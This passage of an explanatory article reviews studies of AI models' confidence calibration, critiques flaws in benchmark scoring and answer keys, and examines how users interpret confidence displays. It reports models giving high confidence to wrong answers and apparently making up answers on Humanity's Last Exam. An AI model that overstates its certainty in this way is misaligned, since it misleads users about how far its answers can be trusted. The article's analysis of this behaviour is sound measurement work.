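| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0% |

The five models ranked below Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from random guessing at 25% confidence, although all of them got more than half the questions right. Their high confidence in wrong answers worsened their scores more than their extra right answers improved them.

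ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated, because the larger model had the better Brier score in every pair they compared from Anthropic and Google. But larger models were also more accurate, which improves the Brier score in this test even if calibration stays the same. The pattern is weaker for ECE. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher ECE than the smaller Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher one than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models weren't always better either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

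Calibration also varied with the type of question. Nearly all the models did well on the calculations and reported confidence that matched their accuracy. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial puzzles and book questions. On the unknowable questions, models tended to report 25%, the figure the instructions gave for a random guess, but often got more than a quarter right. Some of the options may have been more plausible than others. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types.

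The human volunteer had the lowest ECE in the test but took it only once, so we don't know how much their score would vary. The best model's ECE was 0.067, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between runs, so the 0.014 gap between it and the volunteer could easily be chance. The volunteer could also try to look up the book questions online, and got 56% of them right. A time limit other than one minute would probably have changed both accuracy and confidence.

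### Forecasts of future events

Another way to keep answers out of the training data is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. All were settled in October or November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The answer was "yes" to 40% of them, so a model that always answered "no" would have got 60% right. The five models got between 64% and 69%.

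When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong about 27% of the time on average, while a calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time. Their error rates ranged from 15% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 32% for Alibaba's Qwen3. Nel also reported ECE values from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and concluded that GPT-5.2's long reasoning had made its calibration worse.

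The ECE values are probably misleading. Each model was instructed to give its answer and then its confidence that the correct answer was "yes". A model that was 90% sure of "no" should have reported 10%. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but reported less than 50% only once, so it almost certainly reported its confidence in its own answer instead. When a model answered "no" and reported 95%, the scoring treated this as 95% confidence in "yes", so a confident correct answer counted as a severe error.

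The published data support this explanation. Nel's reliability table shows GPT-5.2 with 34% accuracy on answers given with 90% to 100% confidence. But the answers counted as "right" across the whole table add up to 121, which is the number of questions whose answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 actually got 196 questions right. Elsewhere, Nel reports that GPT-5.2 was wrong on 28% of the answers in which it was more than 90% confident, so about 72% of those answers were right. That error rate is still far too high for a calibrated model.

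Nel also reports each model's mean confidence in its own answer, counting a report of 10% as 90% confidence in "no". This gives a fairer estimate of overconfidence because the figure doesn't depend on how a model interpreted the instructions.

| Model | "No" answers | Reports below 50% | Published ECE | Accuracy | Mean confidence in own answer | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points |
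| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points |

All five models were still overconfident, but by much less than the ECE values suggest, and GPT-5.2 was no longer the worst. Only Claude seems to have followed the instructions consistently, which probably explains much of its lead in ECE. The same problem affects Nel's finding that only Claude forecast better than someone who always reported the 40% base rate, because that finding comes from Brier scores calculated in the same way.

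### An implausible result for Kimi K2

The most extreme overconfidence found in any of the five tests is also doubtful. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions from each of four public sets, for 24,000 answers in total. They concluded that weaker models are more overconfident, as in the Dunning-Kruger effect, where people overestimate their ability because they lack the skill to judge it.

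| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 |

Kimi K2's reported accuracy is implausibly low. On HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible of four endings to a passage, it got 6.6% right. Random guessing would get about 25%, and over 1,500 questions the score would rarely differ from that by more than 2 or 3 points. A model could score so far below chance by systematically avoiding the right option, but it is more likely that the grading software failed to find many of Kimi K2's answers in its replies and marked them wrong. Ghosh and Panday don't describe how they extracted or graded the answers, so this is unproven. Kimi K2's accuracy was similar to the other models' in Nel's test.

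The figures for two other models show clearer signs of a recording problem. Ghosh and Panday report that Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence had a mean of 86.0 and a standard deviation of 41.0. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation with that mean is 34.7, which would require every report to be either 0 or 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported standard deviation of 16.1 is also impossible, since the limit with its mean of 99.5 is 7.1. Either some recorded values were outside the scale or the calculation was wrong. Ghosh and Panday cite Claude's large standard deviation as evidence that it adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question, but an impossible figure can't support that claim.

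Lost answers or an overly strict grader would make Kimi K2 look more overconfident than it is. Without Kimi K2, there is little evidence that weaker models are more overconfident. Of the other three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, yet it was overconfident by 19 points, compared with 11 points for the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Rounding, spread and refusals

Models also differ in which confidence values they use. In LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' reports were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. All of the reports from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B were multiples of 5%, but only 18% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were.

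Rounding does little harm to calibration by itself, because rounding to the nearest 5% changes a reported confidence by at most 2.5 percentage points. In LifeEval, Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 99% of its reports but had a lower ECE (0.063) than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.098), which rounded only about half. Unrounded reports, such as 83% instead of 85%, therefore aren't necessarily more reliable.

The spread of reported confidence matters more. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers were right more often when it reported higher confidence. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's reports were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, so it rarely expressed moderate doubt. Gemini 2.5 Pro had even less spread in the test by Ghosh and Panday. Its average confidence was at least 98% on each of the four question sets, although its accuracy ranged from 60% to 92%, and its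 confidence had almost no correlation with whether it was right. Its average confidence in LifeEval was 53%, so it can report lower confidence when a question is explicitly about probability.

Some models decline to answer instead of reporting low confidence. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 nano refused 19% of the time, mostly on questions about the wording of books, while the Claude models almost never refused. Because the test counts each refusal as a calibrated random guess, frequent refusals lower a model's ECE. Each refusal also receives a Brier score of about 0.1875, which makes a good average score slightly worse and a very bad one slightly better.

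Refusals affect accuracy rankings too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this Anthropic model refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and still scored 53%. In the tests the article covers, the model ranked at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. Confidence scores collected with such a substitution would describe a combination of two models.

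### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

The tests appear to disagree about whether models report better-calibrated confidence when they reason for longer. The strongest result in favour is from LifeEval, where the reasoning models' average ECE was a quarter of the chat models'. Their confidence also had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual chance of success, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that these two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam than earlier models.

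The reasoning models' advantage is much smaller on ordinary questions. On true-or-false trivia, Michael and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.10 for the reasoning models and 0.12 for the chat models. On science trivia, the averages were 0.06 and 0.07. Reasoning may help more on LifeEval because a model can estimate its chance of success by thinking about how lifespans vary. It has no similar way to calculate the chance that it has remembered a fact correctly.

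The "reasoning" and "chat" labels are also unreliable. Michael and colleagues assigned them according to how companies market the models. On the law school puzzles, the "chat" model Gemini 2.5 Flash got 97% right, while the two "reasoning" Claude models got 42% and 45%. Calibration on the puzzles tracked accuracy more closely than it tracked the labels. The four models that solved nearly all the puzzles had ECEs between 0.01 and 0.15, and the other seven had ECEs between 0.32 and 0.57. Reasoning can therefore reduce overconfidence by helping a model get more answers right, without making it better at judging whether its answers are right.

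The main evidence that longer reasoning worsens calibration comes from Nel, and much of it disappears once the scoring problem is accounted for. The three models that Nel describes as reasoning for longer or as enhanced for reasoning were still more overconfident (by 12 to 16 points) than the other two (by 4.5 and 9.4 points). But the five models come from five companies and differ in many other ways, so longer reasoning may not explain the gap. The study by Ghosh and Panday doesn't settle the question, because it included no models without extended reasoning for comparison.

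The best comparison of reasoning levels is between the three GPT-5 settings in ConfidenceBench, because the model and the questions are the same. The Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning, 0.117 with standard reasoning and 0.121 with high reasoning. The difference between standard and high is smaller than the variation between runs. Low reasoning may really be worse, but its accuracy was also slightly lower. ECE was 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076 in the same order, a range well within the variation between runs. More reasoning may therefore have improved the Brier score a little, but this test shows no clear sign that it improved calibration.

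Reasoning may have a different effect on whether a model answers at all. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test with many unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer.

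## Can the calibration scores of different models be compared?

Calibration scores can be compared across models, but a better score doesn't always mean that a model is better at judging its own answers. One model can have a lower ECE or Brier score than another because it judges its answers better, or just because it gets more questions right. Mistakes in the answer key and the choice of questions also change the scores, by different amounts for different models.

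### How accuracy affects the scores

Yang and colleagues show that higher accuracy can lower a model's ECE even when its confidence varies, not only when it is constant. Suppose two models both report confidence m₁ on average when they are right and m₀ when they are wrong, but one has accuracy a and the other a lower accuracy b. If both are overconfident in every group of answers, each model's ECE equals its overconfidence gap, and the less accurate model's ECE is higher by

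(a − b) × (1 − m₁ + m₀)

For example, two models with accuracies of 70% and 50% might both report an average confidence of 90% when right and 80% when wrong. Their mean confidence is then nearly the same, at 87% and 85%, but their ECEs are 0.17 and 0.35.

Yang and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models by comparing eight pairs of configurations on five question sets. Three pairs matched a small model with a large one from the same family (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS). The other five compared the same model with more and less reasoning (Qwen3 and GPT-OSS). FreshQA and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, while GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro mostly test reasoning. Across the 40 comparisons, the difference in accuracy and the difference in raw ECE had a correlation of −0.67 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended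 to be relative to the other model's.

That correlation doesn't show how much of the advantage is misleading. It would also appear if the confidence of more accurate models really were a better guide to whether their answers are correct. To separate the two explanations, Yang and colleagues compared the models again with accuracy held equal.

### Three ways to match accuracy

Their framework is called ACE, for Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation. It compares two models in three ways:

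- Instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the two models have the same accuracy on the remaining questions.
- Distribution-aligned comparison keeps every question but gives the more accurate model's wrong answers extra weight, until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
- Candidate-aligned comparison puts both models' answers to each question in a shared pool and asks each model how likely every answer in the pool is to be right.

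If the more accurate model has accuracy a and the target accuracy is b, distribution alignment gives each of the model's right answers a weight of b / a and each wrong answer a weight of (1 − b) / (1 − a).

Suppose model X is right 90% of the time and reports 95% confidence when right and 90% when wrong. Model Y is right 60% of the time and reports 85% when right and 60% when wrong. Their raw Brier scores are

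X: 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.90² = 0.083

Y: 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.60² = 0.158

X has the better score, although it reports 90% confidence in its wrong answers. To match Y's accuracy, X's right answers get a weight of 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 and its wrong answers a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. Its Brier score becomes

X at 60% accuracy: 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.90² = 0.326

Y's score is still 0.158, so the ranking reverses. X's raw score was better because X made few mistakes, and its high confidence in those wrong answers therefore had little effect on the score.

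The target accuracy can also change which model scores better. Y does if both models are matched to any accuracy below about 96%, and X does above that. Matching also makes the result depend on fewer answers. If X answered 100 questions, its ten wrong answers would carry 40% of the total weight, and by a standard formula the weighted sample would be only as precise as 50 equally weighted answers. In the real comparisons, the median loss of precision was about 10%, but in the worst case the weighted sample was only as precise as an equally weighted sample 14% as large.

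### How often the rankings reversed

Yang and colleagues counted a reversal whenever the model with the better raw score had the worse matched score. They tested reported confidence, sampling agreement and a form of token confidence, each with ECE and the Brier score. Between small and large models, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53% (8 of 15 comparisons, from three model pairs and five question sets), depending on the combination. Between models with more and less reasoning, the rate reached 65% with sampling agreement and candidate-aligned comparison. It reached 60% with reported confidence.

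Some of these reversals could be chance. Reversals appeared in 265 of the 720 comparisons, which cover every combination of models, questions, confidence source, score and matching method. Yang and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of the questions, with repeats, and recalculated the scores each time. Only 122 of the 265 reversals appeared in at least 95% of the samples. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies differed by less than 10 points, but above 10 points they didn't keep increasing as the difference grew.

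The three matching methods can disagree about the same pair. The table shows the results for reported confidence from two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA.

| ECE on TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B (41.4% right) | Qwen2.5 72B (71.7% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 32.8 points | 20.6 points |
| Distribution-aligned | 32.8 points | 40.0 points |
| Instance-aligned | 27.0 points | 27.6 points |
| Candidate-aligned | 28.4 points | 18.6 points |

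Which of these two models is better calibrated depends on how they are compared. The larger model does better by 12 points on the raw score, but the smaller one does better by 7 on the distribution-aligned score. On questions where both models had the same outcome, they were almost equal. When both judged the same pool of answers, the larger model was again clearly ahead.

The published results for one of the three size comparisons also appear to contain a mistake. Distribution-aligned comparison should leave the less accurate model's score unchanged. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-OSS 20B is less accurate than GPT-OSS 120B, but its ECE rises from 9.2 to 34.3 points after matching. Both models' matched scores are also identical to those listed for the comparisons between low and high reasoning, which used different target accuracies. The table therefore shows a reversal for this pair that a correct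 calculation might not show, and the reversal rates for model size may be somewhat too high or too low.

The study covered only open models that the researchers ran themselves, so the reversal rates may differ for commercial assistants. The effect of accuracy on the scores is arithmetic, so it applies to any model. It also occurs when answers can be partly right. On programming problems scored by the share of tests passed, raw ECE favoured Qwen2.5 72B over the 7B model by 8.0 points, while distribution-aligned ECE favoured the 7B model by 8.5 points.

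### A calibrated model can fail the matched test

Distribution-aligned comparison can rank an overconfident model above a perfectly calibrated one. Suppose one model reports 90% confidence for every answer and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0. A second model always reports 80% and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0.20. Reweighting the first model's answers to 60% accuracy leaves its confidence at 90%, which raises its ECE to 0.30. The second model's ECE stays at 0.20 because its accuracy is already 60%.

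This problem isn't limited to constant confidence. If a calibrated model reports confidence p for a group of answers, its accuracy in that group after reweighting is

p × w₁ / (p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₀)

where w₁ is the weight of a right answer and w₀ the weight of a wrong one. When the target accuracy is lower than the model's own, w₀ is larger than w₁, and the result is below p at every level between 0 and 1. Any calibrated model will look overconfident after its accuracy is matched to that of a weaker one.

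The method assumes that if the model had been less accurate, its confidence in right answers and its confidence in wrong answers would each have stayed the same. Yang and colleagues state this assumption when they justify the weights. It is reasonable for a model that reports 95% confidence on every question, but wrong for one that lowers its confidence when questions get harder, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did on the life-expectancy questions of Michael and colleagues. For such a model, reweighting increases the share of wrong answers but leaves the confidence in each answer unchanged, whereas harder questions would have lowered it.

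Instance-aligned comparison has a milder version of the same problem, because it also selects questions by their outcome. Suppose the calibrated model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the weaker model gets 60 of those 90 right and no others. The comparison drops the 30 questions that only the calibrated model got right. On the remaining 70, the calibrated model's accuracy is 86% and its confidence is still 90%, so it appears slightly overconfident.

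Candidate-aligned comparison avoids this problem because both models judge the same answers, with none reweighted or removed. Michael and colleagues similarly gave 11 models the same answers. But judging an answer from a pool differs from reporting confidence in one's own answer, and models tend to trust their own answers more.

### When to use raw and matched scores

Raw scores are suitable for finding out how far a model's reported confidence is from its accuracy on a certain kind of question. A doctor who reads "90%" next to an answer, for example, needs to know how often such answers are right. If they are right 90% of the time, the number is reliable, even if the model achieved this by learning more medicine rather than by becoming more cautious.

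Matched scores are useful for comparing the confidence that two models report when they are right and when they are wrong. Researchers can use them to check whether a larger model, or one that reasons for longer, has become better at recognising its mistakes. Model X, for example, reports 90% confidence in its errors, which is clear from its matched score but mostly hidden in its raw score. But matched scores don't measure calibration as researchers usually define it, since a perfectly calibrated model can have a poor matched score.

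Yang and colleagues recommend reporting matched scores alongside raw scores. They suggest distribution-aligned comparison as the default because it uses every answer, with instance-aligned comparison as a check. In 79% of cases, the two methods agreed on whether the raw ranking reversed. They treat candidate-aligned comparison as a diagnostic tool. They say they haven't yet tested whether matched rankings predict which model is more useful in practice, for example when a model has to decide whether to abstain.

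The agreement between the first two methods is limited evidence that they are right, because both select or weight answers by outcome and can therefore give the same wrong result for a calibrated model. Matching is most misleading when the more accurate model is perfectly calibrated, and the error matters less when that model is heavily overconfident. Qwen2.5 72B was heavily overconfident on TriviaQA, with a raw ECE of 20.6 points.

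### Questions that models have already failed

The way questions are chosen can make a model overconfident on them even if it isn't overconfident on other questions. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues tested submitted questions on several leading models before human review. An exact-answer question went to reviewers only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter.

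Such a filter can make equally well-calibrated models look overconfident by different amounts. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, report 80% confidence every time and get 800 right, so both are perfectly calibrated. The organisers then build an exam from only the 200 questions that the first model got wrong. On this exam, the first model's accuracy is 0% and its confidence is still 80%, so its overconfidence gap is 80 points. If the second model got half of the same questions wrong, its accuracy is 50% and its gap is 30 points. Neither model's behaviour has changed, and on new questions like the original 1,000 both would still be right 80% of the time.

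The filter therefore worsens the scores most for the models that the organisers used for filtering, and probably for closely related models that make similar mistakes. Later models were not used for it, which may explain some of the improvement in calibration since the exam's launch.

Phan and colleagues consider the high calibration errors and low accuracy at launch strong evidence that the models make up answers. The filter weakens the support for that conclusion but doesn't remove it. A model that recognised which questions it couldn't answer would have reported low confidence on them, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy would have stayed small even after filtering. The result shows that the models often failed to recognise these questions as too hard, but not how overconfident they are on the questions people normally ask.

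### Wrong answers in the answer key

If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, reports 95% confidence, and takes a test in which 10% of the reference answers are wrong. If those mistakes are spread evenly and the model's own errors never happen to match them, its measured accuracy is

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

The model now appears overconfident by 9.5 points. A calibrated model with 40% accuracy would appear overconfident by only 4 points on the same test, because it would have got many of the affected questions wrong anyway. Mistakes in the answer key therefore worsen the calibration scores of accurate models more, even though higher accuracy usually improves those scores.

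Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong reference answer. The models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, so the filter removes 760 of them and leaves 190. All 50 faulty questions stay in because no model gives the wrong reference answer. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

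*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse checked 321 chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos links the errors to the way the organisers selected questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The organisers later found an error rate of 18% in their own check. FutureHouse checked only chemistry and biology, so its 30% figure may not apply to mathematics, which makes up about two fifths of the exam.

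For *HLE-Verified*, a team at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. It accepted 668, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect a model's score. The team then tested models on the text-only questions before and after correction. The last two columns of the table cover only items where the team changed the question itself or its reference answer.

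| Model | Accuracy, whole exam | Calibration error, whole exam | Accuracy, corrected questions | Calibration error, corrected questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55 → 46 | 14.2% → 48.2% | 70 → 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |
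| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 66 → 57 | 14.2% → 48.5% | 79 → 44 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73 → 63 | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83 → 47 |

On the whole exam, calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points for every model, about as much as accuracy rose. One would expect this if the models' confidence hardly changed and the corrections mainly turned "wrong" answers into right ones. The order of the models stayed almost the same. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max both got 30.0% right before the corrections, and their calibration errors were 11 points apart both before and after. Mistakes in the answer key made all seven models look more overconfident than they were, but explain little of the difference between the models.

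The corrected scores may be slightly too favourable. The reviewers used answers from leading models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. If the experts leaned towards answers the models agreed on, the new answer key would overstate accuracy. The 689 uncertain questions, more than a quarter of the exam, also remain unresolved.

The organisers have revised the exam several times themselves. In April 2025, Phan and colleagues removed errors that outsiders had reported and questions that a web search could easily answer, and replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve. They also maintain HLE-Rolling, a separate version that they continue to correct. Their 17 September 2026 update to it replaced some easy questions with harder ones, which can lower accuracy just as the original filter did. Two models' scores therefore aren't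 comparable if they come from different versions.

The same model can have different calibration errors even on the original, uncorrected questions. *HLE-Verified* reports an error of 40 points for Claude Opus 4.6, while Scale's leaderboard reports 46. The Alibaba team left out questions with images and averaged five runs, so the 6-point difference may have nothing to do with the model.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

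A difference between two models' calibration scores is good evidence about the models if the test meets these conditions:

- Both models take the same version of the test, with the same request for confidence and the same rules for grading and refusals.
- The testers choose the questions without looking at the answers of either model. If they want hard questions, they can choose them by subject or level, or by how often people get them right.
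- Experts have checked the reference answers. If some answers remain in dispute, the testers repeat the comparison without those questions and see whether the result changes.
- The models have similar accuracy, preferably within about 10 points. If they don't, the testers report each model's accuracy and matched scores next to the raw ones.
- The difference is too large to be chance. The testers can check this by resampling the questions many times, using the same sample for both models each time, and counting how often the same model has the better score.

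Calibration scores can sometimes be compared even when the models differ in accuracy. Among overconfident models, higher accuracy usually lowers calibration error, so when the less accurate model has the smaller error, the difference in accuracy can't explain it. On Scale's leaderboard, for example, the second-placed model has a much smaller calibration error than the more accurate model in first place. Matching their accuracy would probably widen that difference.

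## How do assistants show confidence, and how do people read it?

Researchers who test calibration ask the model for a confidence score after every answer. People who use an assistant rarely ask for one, so they judge its answers by the wording and by any links, highlights or warnings on the screen. These cues can help people decide what to check, but only if they differ between right and wrong answers and people understand them.

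### What each display claims

| Display | What it claims | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage ("85% confident") | The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Count how many answers shown with 85% are right |
| Label ("high confidence") | The answer is more likely to be right than one labelled "low" | Compare the accuracy of answers with each label |
| Hedging words ("I'm not sure, but...") | The answer is doubtful, by an unstated amount | Compare the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers |
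| Highlighted passages | Some statements need more checking than others | Compare error rates inside and outside the highlights |
| Links to sources | The linked page supports the statement | Open the page and read it |
| Abstention ("I don't know") | The system has no answer reliable enough to give | Make the system answer anyway and count how often it is right |
| General warning | Some of the assistant's answers are wrong | Find one wrong answer |

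Labels and hedges are less precise than percentages. Testers can check whether answers labelled "high" are right more often than answers labelled "low", but they can't measure calibration until someone assigns a number to each word. A general warning can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, and neither can giving every answer the same confidence.

Two identical percentages can also be produced in different ways. If a user asks an assistant how sure it is and it replies "85%", that is reported confidence. A product could instead compute 85% from token probabilities, agreement among sampled answers or a search for matching web pages, and print it under the answer. A computed score can avoid the clustering of reported confidence at a few round values, but it may measure something other than the chance of being right, such as how closely an answer matches web pages. Users can't interpret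 either number properly unless the product explains how it was produced.

### What current products show

OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* doesn't mention a confidence score. It warns that ChatGPT may express high confidence in wrong answers, and tells users to verify quotes, data and technical information. Web search is available by default, and answers that use it cite their sources. But OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns that ChatGPT can misunderstand or misquote the sources it cites.

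Google's Gemini has offered a computed display of how well its statements match web content, but only on request. Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, as it stood in October 2024, tells users to choose "Double-check response" from a menu under the response. Google Search then looks for web content that is similar to or different from each statement, and highlights a statement in green if it finds content that is probably similar. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a page of design guidance, adds that other statements turn orange or stay unhighlighted, depending on the match. The colours show agreement with web pages, which may repeat the same mistake, and don't give a probability. Google may have changed the feature since 2024. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* also warns that responses in general may be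 inaccurate.

The default displays of Claude, Copilot and Perplexity remain unchecked, so these two examples can't show what is usual across the industry.

Some products compare several models for the user. According to Microsoft, the Researcher tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot has an early-access mode called Model Council, which gives the same question to GPT and Claude, shows both full reports, and summarizes where they agree and diverge. Castellano's *What is Model Council?* describes a Perplexity feature of the same name, available to subscribers on its most expensive plans. It runs three models and uses another to combine their outputs into one answer that shows where they agree and differ. Both products show users agreement between different models, which is different from a model's reported confidence and from agreement among repeated samples from one model. In an article that discusses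 the Perplexity feature, Thomson Reuters warns that agreement between models can itself be dangerous.

In conversations that users shared or donated, many answers probably sounded sourced but gave the reader no link to open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from 2023 to 2025 with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Among answers that contained something to check, 31.9% appeared to appeal to research, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. In a small check, the software that detected these appeals was right only about two thirds of the time, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. The saved records had also lost some links that users may have seen.

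### What people think "85% confident" means

Warren, Eser and colleagues, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, studied American chatbot users in 2025 for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151.

The eight interviewees were 16 to 29 years old and used AI at least weekly. They looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medication's side effects. In one design, the first reply had 85% confidence and the second had 30%. Interviewees gave several different meanings to such confidence displays:

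- the probability that the response is right
- the share of the response that is accurate
- the share of the response that comes from the source it cites
- how far the sources agree
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer.

Several people switched between meanings during the same interview. Only one of those meanings, the probability that the response is right, matches what researchers test when they measure calibration.

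How people interpret a confidence score affects what they do next. Suppose a reply about a drug contains ten statements and has 85% confidence. Someone who reads this as the share of statements that are accurate expects one or two errors and has to find them. Someone who reads it as faithfulness to a source may accept an accurate summary of a bad source. If people think the system has already verified the answer, they may not check it at all. One interviewee said that if the chatbot was very confident, "I wouldn't need to do that".

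Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, although some found them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. Interviews with eight young people can show that these interpretations exist, but not how common they are.

The survey suggests there is demand for confidence displays. Among people who used a chatbot at least monthly, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. But asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked elsewhere online or reviewed the chatbot's sources.

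### How much a display changes people's judgement

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, each participant saw one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the designs of such a study would be of little use if every answer were right, so some participants saw wrong answers, including a starting dose five times the correct one. The answer came with one of six displays:

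- no indicator
- a "high" or "low" confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with wording that expressed high or low confidence.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence display, ratings averaged 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low, and also 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones. The displayed confidence, which the researchers chose, therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects were small, and the effect of displayed confidence didn't differ measurably between percentages, labels, bubbles and wording.

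Interviewees preferred percentages, but before participants learned whether the answer was right, average trust was slightly lower with percentages than with any other format. It was highest with the plain labels.

After the researchers revealed the correct answer, the type of display no longer had a measurable effect on trust. Among people who had seen a confidence display, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the assistant's answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. This fits an earlier result by Rechkemmer and Yin. As *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes it, a model's stated confidence affected what people believed about its answers, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them.

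Warren and colleagues found that trust fell more after a wrong answer shown with high confidence than after a correct answer shown with low confidence, and suggested that cautious displays may be preferable. That comparison doesn't isolate the harm of showing too much confidence, because wrong answers reduce trust at any displayed confidence. Deliberately low confidence scores would also be miscalibrated and could lead people to reject or recheck correct answers.

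The experiment shows how people react to a confidence display, but not whether a calibrated one would help them. The researchers assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the display didn't indicate which answers were right.

### What models know and what readers can tell

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' token confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). Its 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They couldn't see the model's confidence.

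In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For trivia, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

| Model that answered | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
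|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
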